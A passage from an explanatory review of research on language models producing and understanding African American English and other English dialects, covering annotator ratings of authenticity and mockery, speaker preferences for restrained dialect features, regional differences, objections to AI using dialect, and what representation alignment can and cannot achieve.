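Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was as authentic as the human text. On average, annotators didn't find it mocking or offensive, though their ratings of Llama's tweets were close to neutral on both. But all six model averages for mockery were higher than the human ones. Only the difference for Llama's tweets was statistically significant, though with about 120 ratings per average, the study could easily have missed smaller differences. The models also scored higher than real speakers on AAE features, which may indicate exaggeration. Averages can also hide bad cases, such as a Mixtral reply full of spellings like "tuh"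 and "mah" that one annotator strongly agreed sounded like mockery.

Restraint in using dialect features seems to help in other varieties of English. For *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) had native speakers compare two kinds of chatbot reply in Australian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. One used the grammar that people in each country use, and the other used only the features that earlier annotators considered suitable for a chatbot. Averaged across varieties, speakers preferred the restrained reply in 81% of pairs and the other in 4%. For some varieties, the earlier annotators had ruled out up to 90% of the features in the linguistic database behind Multi-VALUE. Only three people judged each variety. Neither reply was in SAE, so the comparison doesn't show whether speakers wanted dialect replies at all. The same limitation applies to Painter and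 colleagues' study, whose raters chose the most dialectal answers.

Whether dialect sounds authentic also depends on where the listener comes from. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) asked 76 dialect speakers whether AI-generated Bavarian answers were ones they would use in daily life. People from Upper Bavaria, the author's own region, rated the answers higher than people from Lower Bavaria did. A single "AAE setting" could also sound more authentic to speakers from some regions than others, since AAE varies by region too.

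The other objection is that a machine has no right to use the dialect, however well it does so. Some interview participants wanted AAE to stay within Black communities. In the video experiment, one person disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, especially if its programmer wasn't Black. More natural output, such as the steered text that AAE speakers preferred in Wu and colleagues' blind ratings, can't address this objection. Involving the community might address part of it. The participant who found ChatGPT's imitation disrespectful said she would be comfortable with a system whose creator or consultants came from her community.

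### Which wishes alignment can serve

Alignment is designed to serve the first wish. If a model represents "He nice" and "He is nice" alike, an AAE speaker doesn't have to rephrase the sentence to get a good answer. But a model that treats "She be late" as meaning that she is late today gets the speaker's meaning wrong. Alignment on pairs that differ only in grammar also wouldn't fix the problems with slang and names that the interview participants described.

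For the second wish, the effect depends on what the tool does. A grammar checker that relied on identical representations and accepted "He is nice" would also have to accept "He nice", so it wouldn't underline the AAE version. Autocomplete and rewriting tools are riskier because they generate text. If they can't detect which variety the user wrote in, they may continue or rewrite everything in SAE, causing the loss of voice that some participants feared.

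Alignment doesn't interfere with the third wish for people who always want standard replies. For people who want dialect replies, the effect depends on how the variety is chosen. Perfect alignment would prevent the model from automatically matching the user's dialect, but a setting that lets users choose the variety could still work if the model wrote good AAE.
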